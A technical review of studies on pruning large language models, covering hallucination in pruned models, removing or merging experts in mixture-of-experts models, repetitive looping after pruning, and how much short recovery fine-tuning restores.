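The first large study of hallucination in pruned models found that they usually hallucinated less than their dense counterparts. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2 in three sizes, Mistral-7B and OPT-IML-30B summarize news, legal contracts and medical trials. They zeroed half the weights with SparseGPT or Wanda, either without a fixed pattern or in the 2:4 pattern, and used three automatic measures to estimate how well each source supported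 its summary. The pruned models had a significantly lower risk of hallucination in 284 of 300 comparisons. In the most favorable cases, their summaries scored more than twice as high as the dense model's.

The researchers also asked people to compare summaries of 100 news articles, without telling them which model had written each one. The pruned versions were made with SparseGPT, using the 2:4 pattern. The table shows how often readers chose each model's summary for each question.

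| Which summary... | Llama-2-7B, dense | Llama-2-7B, pruned | Mistral-7B, dense | Mistral-7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has more hallucinations? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| leaves out more key information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| is closer in meaning to the article? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

The reduction in hallucinations is unlikely to be due to chance for Llama, but 12 against 10 is no real difference for Mistral. Both pruned models' summaries left out more and were more repetitive, and readers more often found the dense model's summary closer to the article.

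Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge and so makes the model rely more on the source. At 50% sparsity, the pruned models' summaries shared more wording with the source than the dense models' summaries did. More shared wording correlated with a lower risk of hallucination, but across only five sparsity levels. In the Llama-2 models, shared wording decreased up to 30% sparsity while the risk was already falling, so copying can't explain that part of the improvement.

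### Facts without a source

Pruning does more harm when the model has no source to copy from. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports an accuracy loss of more than 97% for 2:4-type pruning patterns on FreebaseQA, the factual question-answering test that Jaiswal and colleagues used.

The wrong answers can be elaborate. In an example from *NIRVANA* (2025), a version of Llama-3.1-8B pruned with LLM-Pruner traced Yellowstone's name to a French fur trader called Robert Cenudin, who had supposedly described the place as a "champagne fountain". It added that Thomas Jefferson named the park after him, but Jefferson died in 1826, 46 years before the park was founded. The dense model correctly said that the park is named after the river.

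*PruneCD* (2025) describes a method that makes use of this kind of damage. The method removes a model's layers one at a time to find those whose removal most lowers the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It then removes several of these layers together to make a deliberately less truthful copy, and steers the full model away from that copy's predictions.

### Hallucinations after expert pruning

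Newer results are less favorable to pruning, at least when it removes whole experts. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) used biomedical text to choose which experts to keep in four models, then pruned the rest without retraining. Three language models judged whether each summary was faithful to its source.

On biomedical text, most models stayed near their original hallucination rates until they had lost about half their experts. In one exception, Nemotron 3 Nano's rate when combining several scientific papers into one passage rose from 20.1% to 44.7% at a pruning ratio of 50%.

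On general news, which the calibration text didn't cover, the hallucination rate rose steadily with the pruning ratio. GPT-OSS 20B went from 1.3% to 11.1% with 37.5% of its experts removed. Qwen3.6 35B withstood more pruning, going from 2.7% to 12.2% with 62.5% removed. Up to that ratio, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference, stayed within 2% of the dense models' scores.

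Comparing summaries in pairs can make a heavily pruned model look better than it is. When Yamaguchi and colleagues raised Qwen3.6's pruning ratio from 50% to 75%, the share of comparisons in which judges found its scientific summaries more hallucinated than the dense model's fell from 51% to 20%, but the share of its summaries containing hallucinations rose from 11.9% to 17.9%. At 75%, its summaries had shrunk to 97 words, compared with 205 for the dense model, so they had less room for false statements. Chrysostomou and colleagues' readers also compared summaries in pairs and found more omissions after pruning, so part of the improvement they saw in Llama may have the same cause.

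Serious errors can appear even after light pruning. With a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3 30B changed a concentration in a medical trial from nanograms to milligrams per milliliter, a millionfold difference. Only one of the three judge models, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged the error. Yamaguchi and colleagues also had people check 30 summaries. At pruning ratios of 25% or less, the people and the judge models agreed on which summaries were faithful no more often than expected by chance, though this group had only eight summaries. They agreed much better at ratios of 62.5% and above, where the faults were more obvious. The low hallucination rates after light pruning are therefore less certain than the increases after heavy pruning.

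## Removing whole experts from mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory for the amount of computation they do. Qwen3-30B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In each layer, the router picks eight of 128 experts, but the other 120 have to stay in GPU memory because the next token may need them. The model takes up 61 GB at 16 bits per weight. Experts account for most of that, so deleting half of them saves nearly half the memory.

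The layer adds up the outputs of the chosen experts:

h(x) = Σₖ gₖ(x) fₖ(x)

Here x is the token's hidden state, fₖ(x) is the output of expert k, and gₖ(x) is the gate value, the weight the router gives that expert. The gate values of the chosen experts usually sum to one.

### How REAP chooses experts

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by how much it adds to the layer's output when the router uses it:

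Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) · ‖fⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens sent to expert j

Suppose the router sends 1,000 tokens to one expert, each time with a gate value of 0.1 and an output of length 2, so the expert scores 0.2. A second expert gets only 50 tokens, but with a gate value of 0.4 and an output of length 3, so it scores 1.2. REAP deletes the first expert, whereas a rule based on frequency of use would delete the second, even though it contributes more to each token it processes. After the deletion, the router picks its eight experts from those that remain.

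The rule for choosing which experts to remove can determine whether the model still works. When Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, its average score on code tests was 61.9% with REAP and 1.0% with the frequency rule.

REAP scores every expert separately, although experts work in groups. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes HOPE, a newer rule that also counts how much pairs of experts contribute together. Suppose two experts each add 1 unit to the output. Deleting both causes a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 if they work on different tokens, but (1 + 1)² = 4 if they work on the same token and push in the same direction. HOPE therefore avoids deleting both members of such a pair. With half the experts removed, it beat REAP in every test on long software tasks, by 2.8 points on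 average.

### Why merging does more harm to writing

Merging averages the weights of several experts to make one. It sounds gentler than deletion, and earlier studies found that it preserved multiple-choice scores better. But the router normally changes the mix of two experts from token to token, and a merged expert has a fixed mix. If r is the first expert's share of the pair's total gate value, and α is its fixed share in the merged expert, the squared error is:

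(gᵢ + gⱼ)² · (r − α)² · ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²

Suppose two experts output 6 and 2 and have a total gate value of 0.5. The router gives the first expert 90% of this value on half the tokens and 10% on the other half, and the second expert gets the rest. Their combined output is therefore 2.8 on the first half and 1.2 on the second. Replacing both with one expert that outputs their average, 4, gives 2.0 on every token, which is always off by 0.8. Deleting the second expert instead leaves 2.7 and 0.3 before the router selects a replacement. The output barely changes on the first half of the tokens, while the error on the second half depends on the replacement.

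This doesn't prove that deletion is always better. A bad replacement can cause a larger error than merging would, and the formula is based on the assumption that averaging experts' weights also averages their outputs, which is generally untrue. Tests by Lasby and colleagues are stronger evidence. They compared REAP with two merging methods, HC-SMoE and M-SMoE, after removing half the experts from Qwen3-30B.

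| Average score (%) | Multiple choice | Code | Math | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.1 | 55.8 | 88.7 | 81.1 |
| REAP | 50.3 | 54.1 | 85.7 | 71.8 |
| HC-SMoE | 54.2 | 36.4 | 72.8 | 0.8 |
| M-SMoE | 45.1 | 39.7 | 83.1 | 72.5 |

HC-SMoE was the best method for multiple choice but nearly useless for creative writing. M-SMoE matched REAP on creative writing here, but on another model, GLM-4.5-Air, it scored 39.1% to REAP's 75.4%. Merging can therefore preserve writing ability, but not reliably. Lasby and colleagues suggest that an averaged expert is good enough to choose between options but not to write an answer token by token. In their tests, the merged models' text was more repetitive, and their next-token distributions diverged faster from the original model's as the answer grew longer.

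In REAP's own row, multiple-choice scores fell by 22 points and code scores by less than 2, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is partly because Lasby and colleagues used programming examples as calibration data to choose which experts to remove. When they used general web text instead, multiple-choice scores rose only slightly, but code scores collapsed, in some cases to zero.

### Half the experts, nearly the same code

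REAP's strongest results come from two very large models. Removing half the experts lowered the average code score from 63.6% to 61.9% in Qwen3-Coder-480B and from 63.1% to 62.4% in Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Both models also stayed within about two points of their original scores, or above them, on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs.

"Nearly lossless" is a fair description of these models' code but not of the models as a whole, because other abilities declined more. Kimi-K2's multiple-choice average fell from 78.0% to 64.3%. Its score for using software tools over several turns of conversation fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, even though the calibration data included examples of tool use.

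### Five tasks at a web-hosting company

REAP did less well on tasks from the products of Hostinger, a web-hosting company. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested it on five such tasks, with 2,000 requests for each. Three need only a short answer: whether a customer's description of a website mentions colors or fonts, what the customer's brand is called, and which category a product belongs to. For the fourth, the model writes one or two sentences about what a domain name would be good for. For the fifth, it writes a complete marketing email as a web page, typically about 2,700 tokens long.

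They pruned Qwen3-30B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which is about the same size, without retraining either model. They compared REAP with REAM, a newer merging method that averages the less important experts into the ones REAP would keep. REAM doesn't add up the gate values of merged experts, so the error formula above doesn't apply to it directly. The table shows retention, the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's.

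| Retention (%) | REAP, 25% removed | REAP, 50% removed | REAM, 25% removed | REAM, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, short answers | 101.5 | 99.1 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, writing | 93.6 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 51.8 |
| Nemotron, short answers | 96.0 | 79.9 | 89.1 | 79.0 |
| Nemotron, writing | 95.9 | 42.8 | 51.6 | 28.5 |

REAP, which deletes experts, was significantly better than REAM, which merges them, in 16 of 20 comparisons and significantly worse in two. Qwen3-30B kept more of its writing quality with half its experts deleted by REAP than with a quarter merged by REAM. Rasymas and Kvedaras note that REAM's developers had found REAM slightly ahead of REAP on standard generation benchmarks at 25% compression. But that comparison used each method's best result from ten calibration mixtures, and on average the two methods were level.

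Some of these averages overstate how well the pruned models perform. The 99.1% for short answers combines a 6.7-point loss on product categories with a 4.2-point gain on brand names. The gain came mostly from the pruned model naming brands more often, which always helped because every test request contained one. About a quarter of requests in the company's real traffic contain no brand. Nemotron's 95.9% for writing is also unreliable, because the original model scored only 12.8 out of 100 on emails. On domain descriptions alone, Nemotron kept 90.0% of its original score.

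Qwen3-30B may have lost so much more here than on code because the emails are long and have strict format rules, and because only 8.7% of the tokens in Hostinger's calibration data came from answers. Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest giving answers more weight, but they haven't tested it. Size can't explain the difference, because Lasby and colleagues tested a slightly different version of Qwen3-30B that kept 97% of its code score with half its experts removed.

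### Broken layouts and borrowed English

Removing experts mostly damaged the emails' format. An email scored zero if it failed a basic check, such as whether it was valid JSON or fit on a phone screen. Failed checks accounted for about 90% or more of every significant drop in score. Among the emails that passed, the average score fell only from 79.2 to 76.5 after REAP removed half of Qwen3-30B's experts.

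| Qwen3-30B emails | Original | REAP, 50% removed | REAM, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 1.1% | 5.4% | 12.2% |
| Layout too wide for a phone | 10.0% | 35.1% | 51.7% |
| Ran to the 32,768-token limit | 0.3% | 5.1% | 10.8% |

The runaway emails repeated text until they hit the limit. They also increased the computation needed to run the smaller model, as the REAM version generated twice as many tokens as the original for the same 2,000 requests.

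Format checks can also mislead. The original Qwen3-30B often left out the outer web-page wrapper from its emails, and the company's rules gave those emails zero. Rasymas and Kvedaras relaxed this rule and one about unsubscribe links, which raised the original model's score from 26.1 to 70.2. Under the strict rules, removing a quarter of the experts with REAP would have seemed to nearly double the quality of the emails, to 51.3, largely because the pruned model included the wrapper more often.

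For domain descriptions, the English prompt asked for a text beginning "This domain is" in the customer's language. Pruned models more often copied the opening in English and then switched to the customer's language, as in the Indonesian answer "This domain adalah...". In Qwen3-30B, this happened in 3.3% of non-English answers before pruning, 11.5% after REAP removed a quarter of the experts and 39.6% after REAM merged a quarter.

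After REAP removed 25% of the experts, the share of acceptable descriptions fell from 92.6% to 76.6% in languages other than English and rose slightly in English. The copied opening explains only about a third of that loss. It also makes the comparison between languages unfair, because an English answer can't fail by starting in English. At least 68% of the calibration text was English, so REAP may have removed experts that were important for other languages. The study can't separate these causes. It also compressed each model only once per setting, and its data is private, so nobody else can repeat it on the same requests.

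### Looping with a quarter of the experts

Removing three-quarters of the experts causes much more looping. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) used REAP to cut Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model, from 256 experts per layer to 64. At 2 bits per weight, the pruned model fits in a 12 GiB file. It solved 71 of 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and looped until it hit the token limit on 44. The unpruned model, also at 2 bits, solved 107 and never looped to the limit. The experts the two models share are bit-for-bit identical, so the pruning, not the low precision, must have caused the loops.

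Jha tried the simplest remedies first. A presence penalty lowers the logit of every token that appears in the recent text, here by 1.5. At a temperature of 1, this makes a used token about 4.5 times less likely relative to an unused one. By default, the penalty covers only the last 64 tokens, which is shorter than many of the loops, so Jha extended this to 20,480. Loops fell from 44 to 25, and the model solved 86 problems instead of 71. On 124 other problems, the gain was smaller (74 to 80) and could be due to chance.

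Claude Opus 5.5 designed the next remedy, a direct edit to the weights. The edit removed the signals that four attention heads produced most strongly during loops. This raised the score from 71 to 81 on the problems used to design it, but on the 124 other problems, the model solved 68 with the edit and 74 without it.

Generating the answer again worked better. A program checks the text as the model writes and stops the model if the text ends in a block of up to 6,000 characters repeated several times in a row. When this happens, or when the answer reaches the token limit, the model starts over with new random choices, up to three attempts in all. On saved output, the repetition check caught 72 of 74 runaway answers and would have wrongly stopped only 2 of 360 that passed.

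With the presence penalty on, the pruned model solved 89 of 130 new problems at the first attempt and 104 after redrawing. Unlike pass@k, the rule for redrawing doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so a user would get the full benefit.

### Adding small corrections

In Jha's early tests, running the model again fixed about as many unfinished answers as training did. The final comparison therefore let both versions redraw their answers, which set a harder standard for any method that changes the model.

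The training adds LoRA-style corrections to each of the three weight matrices in every expert that remains. It also restores two deleted experts per layer, for a total of 66. Jha trained one layer at a time, on ordinary documents and on the pruned model's own long answers. For a given input, let y be the combined output of the original experts, f⁰ the output of the pruned layer, and f its output with the corrections. Leaving out the weights that make every document count equally, the loss is:

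L = (Σ‖y − f‖² + 0.01 Σ‖f − f⁰‖²) / Σ‖y − f⁰‖²

The first term pulls the layer toward the original output, and the second keeps the corrections small. The loss starts at 1, before the corrections have any effect. Training took about six hours on one machine. In a typical layer, it removed only 23% of the error on text held back from training.

Even so, the corrected model solved 116 of the 130 new problems, compared with 104 for the penalty and redrawing alone. Jha had chosen the problems and the decision rule in advance, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 3 to 15 percentage points. Surprisingly, the corrections prevented more wrong answers (from 16 down to 8) than loops (from 9 down to 4). They made the full test take 1.7 times as long and brought no clear gain on two older sets of short programming problems.

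Jha repeated the experiment on two more models, again keeping a quarter of the experts.

| Problems solved out of 130 | Penalty and redrawing | With corrections as well | Unpruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.5-122B | 104 | 116 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 63 | 109 | not tested |
| Laguna-S-2.1 | 36 | 57 | 119 |

In the third model, Laguna, the corrections closed only a quarter of the gap to the unpruned model. Without them, 220 of its 293 attempts ended in a loop, and redrawing helps little when most attempts fail in the same way. Laguna had also failed a test that Jha's plan required it to pass before going further. Jha continued anyway and discloses this in the paper.

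The same recipe worked on all three models without any tuning, which makes a lucky result unlikely. But every main test used the same 130 easy and medium programming problems, and Jha trained each version only once. The experiments also don't separate the gain due to the corrections from the gain due to the two restored experts, or compare the method with other kinds of recovery training.

### Short fine-tuning after expert pruning

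Two 2026 studies reach very different estimates of how much ordinary fine-tuning restores after expert pruning. In *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026) remove the experts that the router selects least often while the model generates its own text. They then train LoRA matrices on only the attention layers, for one pass over 2,000 conversations. When they removed a quarter of the experts from GPT-OSS-20B, average retention was 78.5% without this training and 98.9% with it. When they used the REAP pruning rule instead, the figures were 77.9% and 97.7%, so fine-tuning mattered far more than which of the two rules they used.

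However, the study's "generative" score is the logarithm of perplexity on existing text, so it doesn't test the model's own writing. That score improved from 5.12 to 2.18, almost back to the original 2.17. The pruned Qwen3-30B ended with a better perplexity than the original, so some of the apparent recovery may be the ordinary benefit of extra training rather than repair.

In *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, Hyeon and Do (2026) found a much smaller recovery on a broader set of 28 tests, which included math and code. They compressed Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 by pruning or merging between a quarter and a half of the experts, then trained each compressed version once on 3,000 web texts. The original models averaged 48.4%, the compressed ones 39.0% and the retrained ones 42.5%, so retraining closed 37% of the gap.

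Recovery training helped much more when it updated more of the model. Training only the routers gained 0.2 points, training routers and experts gained 2.3, and training everything gained 3.5. Retraining a router can change which experts the model uses but can't recreate the removed ones. With half the experts removed, the compressed models used exactly the same experts as the original in only about 8% of cases. The extra gain from training everything suggests that the damage also spreads to parts of the model that compression didn't change.

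Scores recovered mostly on multiple-choice questions and questions that ask for written reasoning. Scores on the other math tests and on code barely changed, and in the pruned models they fell slightly, perhaps because general web text contains too little math and code. When asked what forces such as gravity are made of, Gemma 4 with half its experts removed produced degenerate text. After fine-tuning, it wrote a clear explanation for a child, but wrongly said that a ball thrown into the air "stays in the sky".

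## What a short standard fine-tune restores

Much of the research on repairing pruned models follows a recipe that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023 with LLM-Pruner:

1. Prune the model.
2. Attach LoRA's thin matrices.
3. Train the thin matrices on a cleaned version of Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers, going through the data twice.
4. Merge the thin matrices into the weights.

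Ma and colleagues report that pruning took three minutes and training took three hours. They tested the method on three models, removing 20% of each model's parameters.

| | Dense | Pruned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, average accuracy | 63.3% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| LLaMA-7B, perplexity | 12.6 | 19.1 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-13B, average accuracy | 65.0% | 61.8% | 64.0% |
| LLaMA-13B, perplexity | 11.6 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
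| Vicuna-7B, average accuracy | 62.8% | 56.3% | 57.7% |
| Vicuna-7B, perplexity | 16.1 | 25.7 | 19.7 |

Fine-tuning recovered 39% of the accuracy that LLaMA-7B lost to pruning, 70% for LLaMA-13B and 22% for Vicuna. The paper's headline figure, that the pruned and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B keeps 95% of the dense model's accuracy, comes from a slightly better version of the pruning rule. The model pruned with that version already kept 90% before fine-tuning.

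Fine-tuning also narrows the gap between good and bad pruning rules. When Ma and colleagues pruned LLaMA-13B by weight size, accuracy was 10.7 points lower than with their own rule. After fine-tuning, the difference was 1.9 points. But the LLaMA-7B model they had pruned without grouping connected weights still had a perplexity above 13,000 after fine-tuning.

Perplexity fell quickly in the first 300 training steps and then slowly rose again. Ma and colleagues warn that a model trained for too long can overfit to Alpaca and get worse at other tasks.

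The accuracy tests all supply the possible answers, so they don't measure how well the models write. Ma and colleagues published a few examples of the pruned models' writing, which read about as well as the unpruned models' output. However, they noticed that the pruned models sometimes repeated themselves or wrote meaningless sentences in longer outputs.

### From two minutes to eight days

Researchers use "brief" for very different amounts of training. Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, trained LoRA matrices for 200 steps, which took about two minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2026), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, ran one LoRA fine-tune for 196 hours to compare it with their own method, which uses much less compute.

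| Study | Training text | Compute time |
|---|---|---|
| Nema and colleagues | 256 passages, at most 33,000 tokens | 2 minutes |
| Wagner and colleagues, one layer at a time | 2,048 passages, at most 8.4 million tokens | 1.4 to 1.5 hours |
| Ma and colleagues | 50,000 instructions, used twice | 3 hours |
| Wagner and colleagues, LoRA | 131,072 passages, at most 537 million tokens | 19 to 196 hours |

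### Perplexity after 200 steps

Nema and colleagues zeroed the smallest weights in four models, then trained each model on short passages of web text. They trained with LoRA, using matrices that held about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. For these results, they also used the unpruned model as a teacher.

| Model | Sparsity | Dense perplexity | Pruned | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
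| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 11.8 | 920.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 26.7 | 148.2 | 43.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 50% | 20.7 | 55.8 | 31.7 |
| Nemotron-Mini-4B | 30% | 18.5 | 50.1 | 22.0 |

The paper describes the Qwen2.5-7B result as a 97% reduction in perplexity, which makes the recovery sound more complete than it is. The repaired model's perplexity of 24.3 is still twice the dense model's, so the repaired model typically gives the correct next token half the probability that the dense model does. Perplexity also exaggerates differences when it is large, because it is the exponential of the average loss. Measured by average loss, training repaired 83% of the damage to Qwen2.5-7B, 72% of the damage to Qwen3-4B and 57% of the damage to Phi-2.

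Much of this damage was avoidable, because pruning by weight size does far more damage than pruning with a rule like Wanda. Two minutes of training can therefore repair much of the damage from a poor pruning rule, but the damage a good rule leaves may be harder to repair.

The Qwen2.5-7B figure is also uncertain because the paper contradicts itself, saying in one place that the GPU had room to train this model at 16 bits per weight beside its teacher and in another that the model had to be cut to 8 bits to fit. This matters because the 8-bit versions of the pruned models had perplexities of only 22 to 31. Nema and colleagues also trained the model without a teacher, which needs much less memory. On a larger set of test passages, perplexity fell from 1,090 to 27.5 without the teacher and to 28.8 with it. Across the four models, each kind of training gave lower perplexity on two, so the teacher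 made no consistent difference.

### Putting back what an attention head lost

LoRA takes no account of what pruning removed. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, developed a method called RestoreLCC that measures the loss first. They run the same texts through the dense and pruned models and subtract the outputs of each attention head:

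δ = z_dense − z_pruned

A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, turns these differences into a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. Training then decides how far to move along each direction, and the method adds the result to the head's output:

c = Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ + b

RestoreLCC trains only the numbers βᵢ and the vector b, and only for 10% to 25% of the heads. It chooses these heads by checking whether restoring the lost part of a head's output helps a small classifier tell a right answer from a similar wrong one.

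Once training ends, c is the same for every text, so it can't fully repair errors that differ between texts. Suppose a head outputs (3, 4) for one text and (5, 1) for another, and pruning changes these to (2, 4) and (4, 1). Adding (1, 0) repairs both. But if pruning had changed the second output to (6, 1), the two errors would point in opposite directions, and no fixed vector could repair both.

Feng and colleagues trained pruned versions of LLaMA-7B on Alpaca with LoRA and with RestoreLCC. The dense model's average accuracy was 60.0%. Its perplexity was 5.68, lower than in Ma and colleagues' tests because the two studies measured perplexity differently.

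| Accuracy (perplexity) | Pruned | LoRA | RestoreLCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 54.1% (7.26) | 56.3% (7.09) | 58.8% (6.93) |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 49.0% (11.04) | 51.7% (9.32) | 55.0% (8.99) |
| SlimGPT (width pruning), 20% | 57.5% (7.46) | 58.5% (7.66) | 59.8% (7.53) |

RestoreLCC had the higher accuracy in all three cases. After width pruning, both methods raised accuracy but made perplexity slightly worse.

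It is less clear why RestoreLCC did better. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points when Feng and colleagues trained b alone, so they credit the directions they extract from the lost outputs. But these directions span every dimension of the head's output, so a weighted sum of them can equal any vector, and so can b. Both versions can therefore reach the same c, and the difference must come from how training proceeds or from chance.

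RestoreLCC's advantage over LoRA may not carry over to other pruned models. In one set of results from *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact*, a 2026 paper on structured pruning, a pruned LLaMA3-8B kept 63% of the dense model's average score with LoRA and only 54% with RestoreLCC.

### Repairing one layer at a time

Wagner and colleagues avoid training the whole model at once. They give each pruned layer the output of the pruned layers before it, and adjust its surviving weights until its own output is close to what the dense model produces at the same point:

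L = ‖y_dense − f(X; M ⊙ θ)‖²

X is the layer's input, θ its weights, and M the mask that zeroes the deleted ones. Jha repaired pruned mixture-of-experts models in a similar way, but added small matrices instead of changing the weights.

For comparison, Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model with a form of LoRA that keeps deleted weights at zero.

| | Pruned only | One layer at a time | LoRA on the whole model |
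|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-3-8B, 50% sparsity** | | | |
| Perplexity | 9.14 | 7.68 | 7.70 |
| Accuracy | 56.6% | 58.2% | 58.1% |
| Training time | none | 1.4 hours | 19 hours |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2:4 pattern** | | | |
| Perplexity | 16.01 | 8.93 | 8.89 |
| Accuracy | 59.6% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Training time | none | 1.5 hours | 196 hours |

The layer-by-layer method gave almost the same results as the LoRA method with 1/64 as much text. It also needs less memory, because only the layer being trained has to be on the GPU. A single 80 GB GPU was enough for a 32-billion-parameter model, while the LoRA method needed 275 GB without memory-saving measures.

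Training half a layer or several layers at a time gave about the same quality. Training each weight matrix separately usually did worse, probably because the matrices then can't compensate for one another's errors. For Qwen2.5-14B at 60% sparsity, perplexity was 76.1 after training matrix by matrix and 9.2 after training layer by layer, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 64.7% and 65.3%. Evidently, a model can have good accuracy after recovery training and still predict ordinary text very badly.

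The results from Nema, Feng, Wagner and their colleagues all come from perplexity and from tests that supply the possible answers. They show that a short fine-tune makes a pruned model better at predicting and choosing among existing texts, but they don't measure what the model writes.

### Loops that remain after fine-tuning

To measure writing, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models, one pruned by width and one by depth, on Alpaca and had them continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens. The table shows how many of the texts became repetitive.

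| | Dense model | Width-pruned, fine-tuned | Depth-pruned, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 5.9% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 26.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% |

Even after the standard fine-tune, the pruned models looped at least twice as often as the dense model. Most of their texts were repetitive under greedy decoding. FOCUS and RePAIR address this problem.

Lee and colleagues don't give the pruned models' rates before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much looping the fine-tune removed. They also describe fine-tuning only the pruned models. Alpaca's answers look little like encyclopedia articles, so training on them might make any model worse at continuing an article, and part of the gap could come from the fine-tuning data rather than from pruning.

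The Alpaca data could explain the whole gap only if training on it raised the dense model's looping under greedy decoding from 27% to about 63%. That seems unlikely after a short LoRA fine-tune, but only testing a dense model with the same training could rule it out.

### What the training data adds

Two studies gave the unpruned model the same recovery training as the pruned models, though neither counted loops. Nema and colleagues found that their 200 steps had no measurable effect on unpruned models. Salim and colleagues trained an unpruned Llama model on 1.5 million tokens of Alpaca prompts. Its score fell from 72.3% to 72.0% on GSM8K and from 76.4% to 74.8% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Any improvement in these studies' pruned models was therefore probably real recovery.

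With other data, some of the gain comes from new learning. After Ma and colleagues pruned 10% of ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese-English model, and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, its average accuracy was 47.3%, slightly above the dense model's 47.1%. They suggest that the model had seen little English before and learned some from Alpaca. A width-pruned LLaMA-13B scored 63.4% after RestoreLCC, compared with 62.6% for the dense model. Recovery alone can't raise a model above its original score, although differences this small could be due to chance.

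The effect is much larger when the training examples come from the task being tested. In *Tailored-LLaMA*, Aftab and Davy (2024) removed half of LLaMA-7B's parameters and fine-tuned several copies of the pruned model, each on different data.

| Accuracy at 50% pruning | BoolQ | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 59.1% | 37.3% |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 59.4% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on BoolQ examples | 76.2% | 38.4% |
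| Fine-tuned on HellaSwag examples | 59.9% | 61.7% |

The copy trained on BoolQ almost matched the dense model's 76.5% on that test, but barely improved on HellaSwag. Aftab and Davy report that their method restores 86.5% of the dense model's average accuracy at this pruning ratio. The 86.5% figure uses each test's score from the copy trained for that test, so no single model reached it.

### Stopping recovers before accuracy

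Fine-tuning a pruned model on its own specialty can greatly reduce looping. Siam and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune their pruned math models on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems and their pruned code models on 7,000 Python examples, with two passes over the data. They generated answers with greedy decoding and counted an answer as a "trap" if the model got stuck in a loop or never produced the end-of-text token.

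| 35% of MLP neurons removed | Dense accuracy | Pruned | Fine-tuned | Traps, pruned | Traps, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B math | 94.5% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 99.6% | 18.1% |
| 1.5B math | 84.0% | 22.4% | 51.3% | 58.5% | 10.5% |
| 7B code | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5B code | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% | 92.0% | 1.5% |

After the short fine-tune, the code models almost never fell into traps, but the smaller one still solved only half as many problems as its dense version. Its ability to finish a program recovered much more than its ability to write a correct one.

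Siam and colleagues don't report fine-tuning the dense models, but their most lightly pruned models are a reasonable substitute. With 5% of the neurons removed, the same training changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points in any of the four models. Extra practice on math or code therefore explains little of the improvement when 35% are removed.

The result may be better here than in Lee and colleagues' test partly because the training data closely matched the task. The clear ending in every training example may also have helped, since many of the 7B math model's traps had begun only after it gave the right answer. Such a model mainly has to relearn when to stop, whereas a 200-token continuation of a Wikipedia article has no clear ending.

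The math model was still unreliable after fine-tuning. Its trap rate was 10.4% with 15% of the neurons removed, 5.4% with 20% removed and 22.8% with 30% removed. Siam and colleagues ran each test once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but around a fifth of the answers failed to end properly at the heavier pruning ratios.

### When training changes almost nothing

Salim and colleagues found far less recovery when they applied ordinary supervised fine-tuning to width-pruned Llama models, using 2.5 million tokens. GSM8K scores fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 18.7% to 18.5% at a pruning ratio of 10%, from 4.2% to 4.1% at 30%, and from 1.5% to 1.4% at 50%.

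This doesn't show that the damage was permanent. Salim and colleagues updated all the weights, but with a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) 20 to 200 times smaller than those Siam and colleagues used for LoRA. Full fine-tuning usually needs a smaller rate than LoRA, but with so little data the training may have changed the model too little to matter.

The main experiments used 1.5 million tokens and distillation from a larger model, partly on text the pruned model had generated. The average score rose by 1.0 percentage point with Alpaca prompts, 0.9 with a mixture of Alpaca and math problems, and 0.5 with math problems alone. The paper concludes that instruction data restores the most, but a half-point difference is weak support for choosing one dataset over another.

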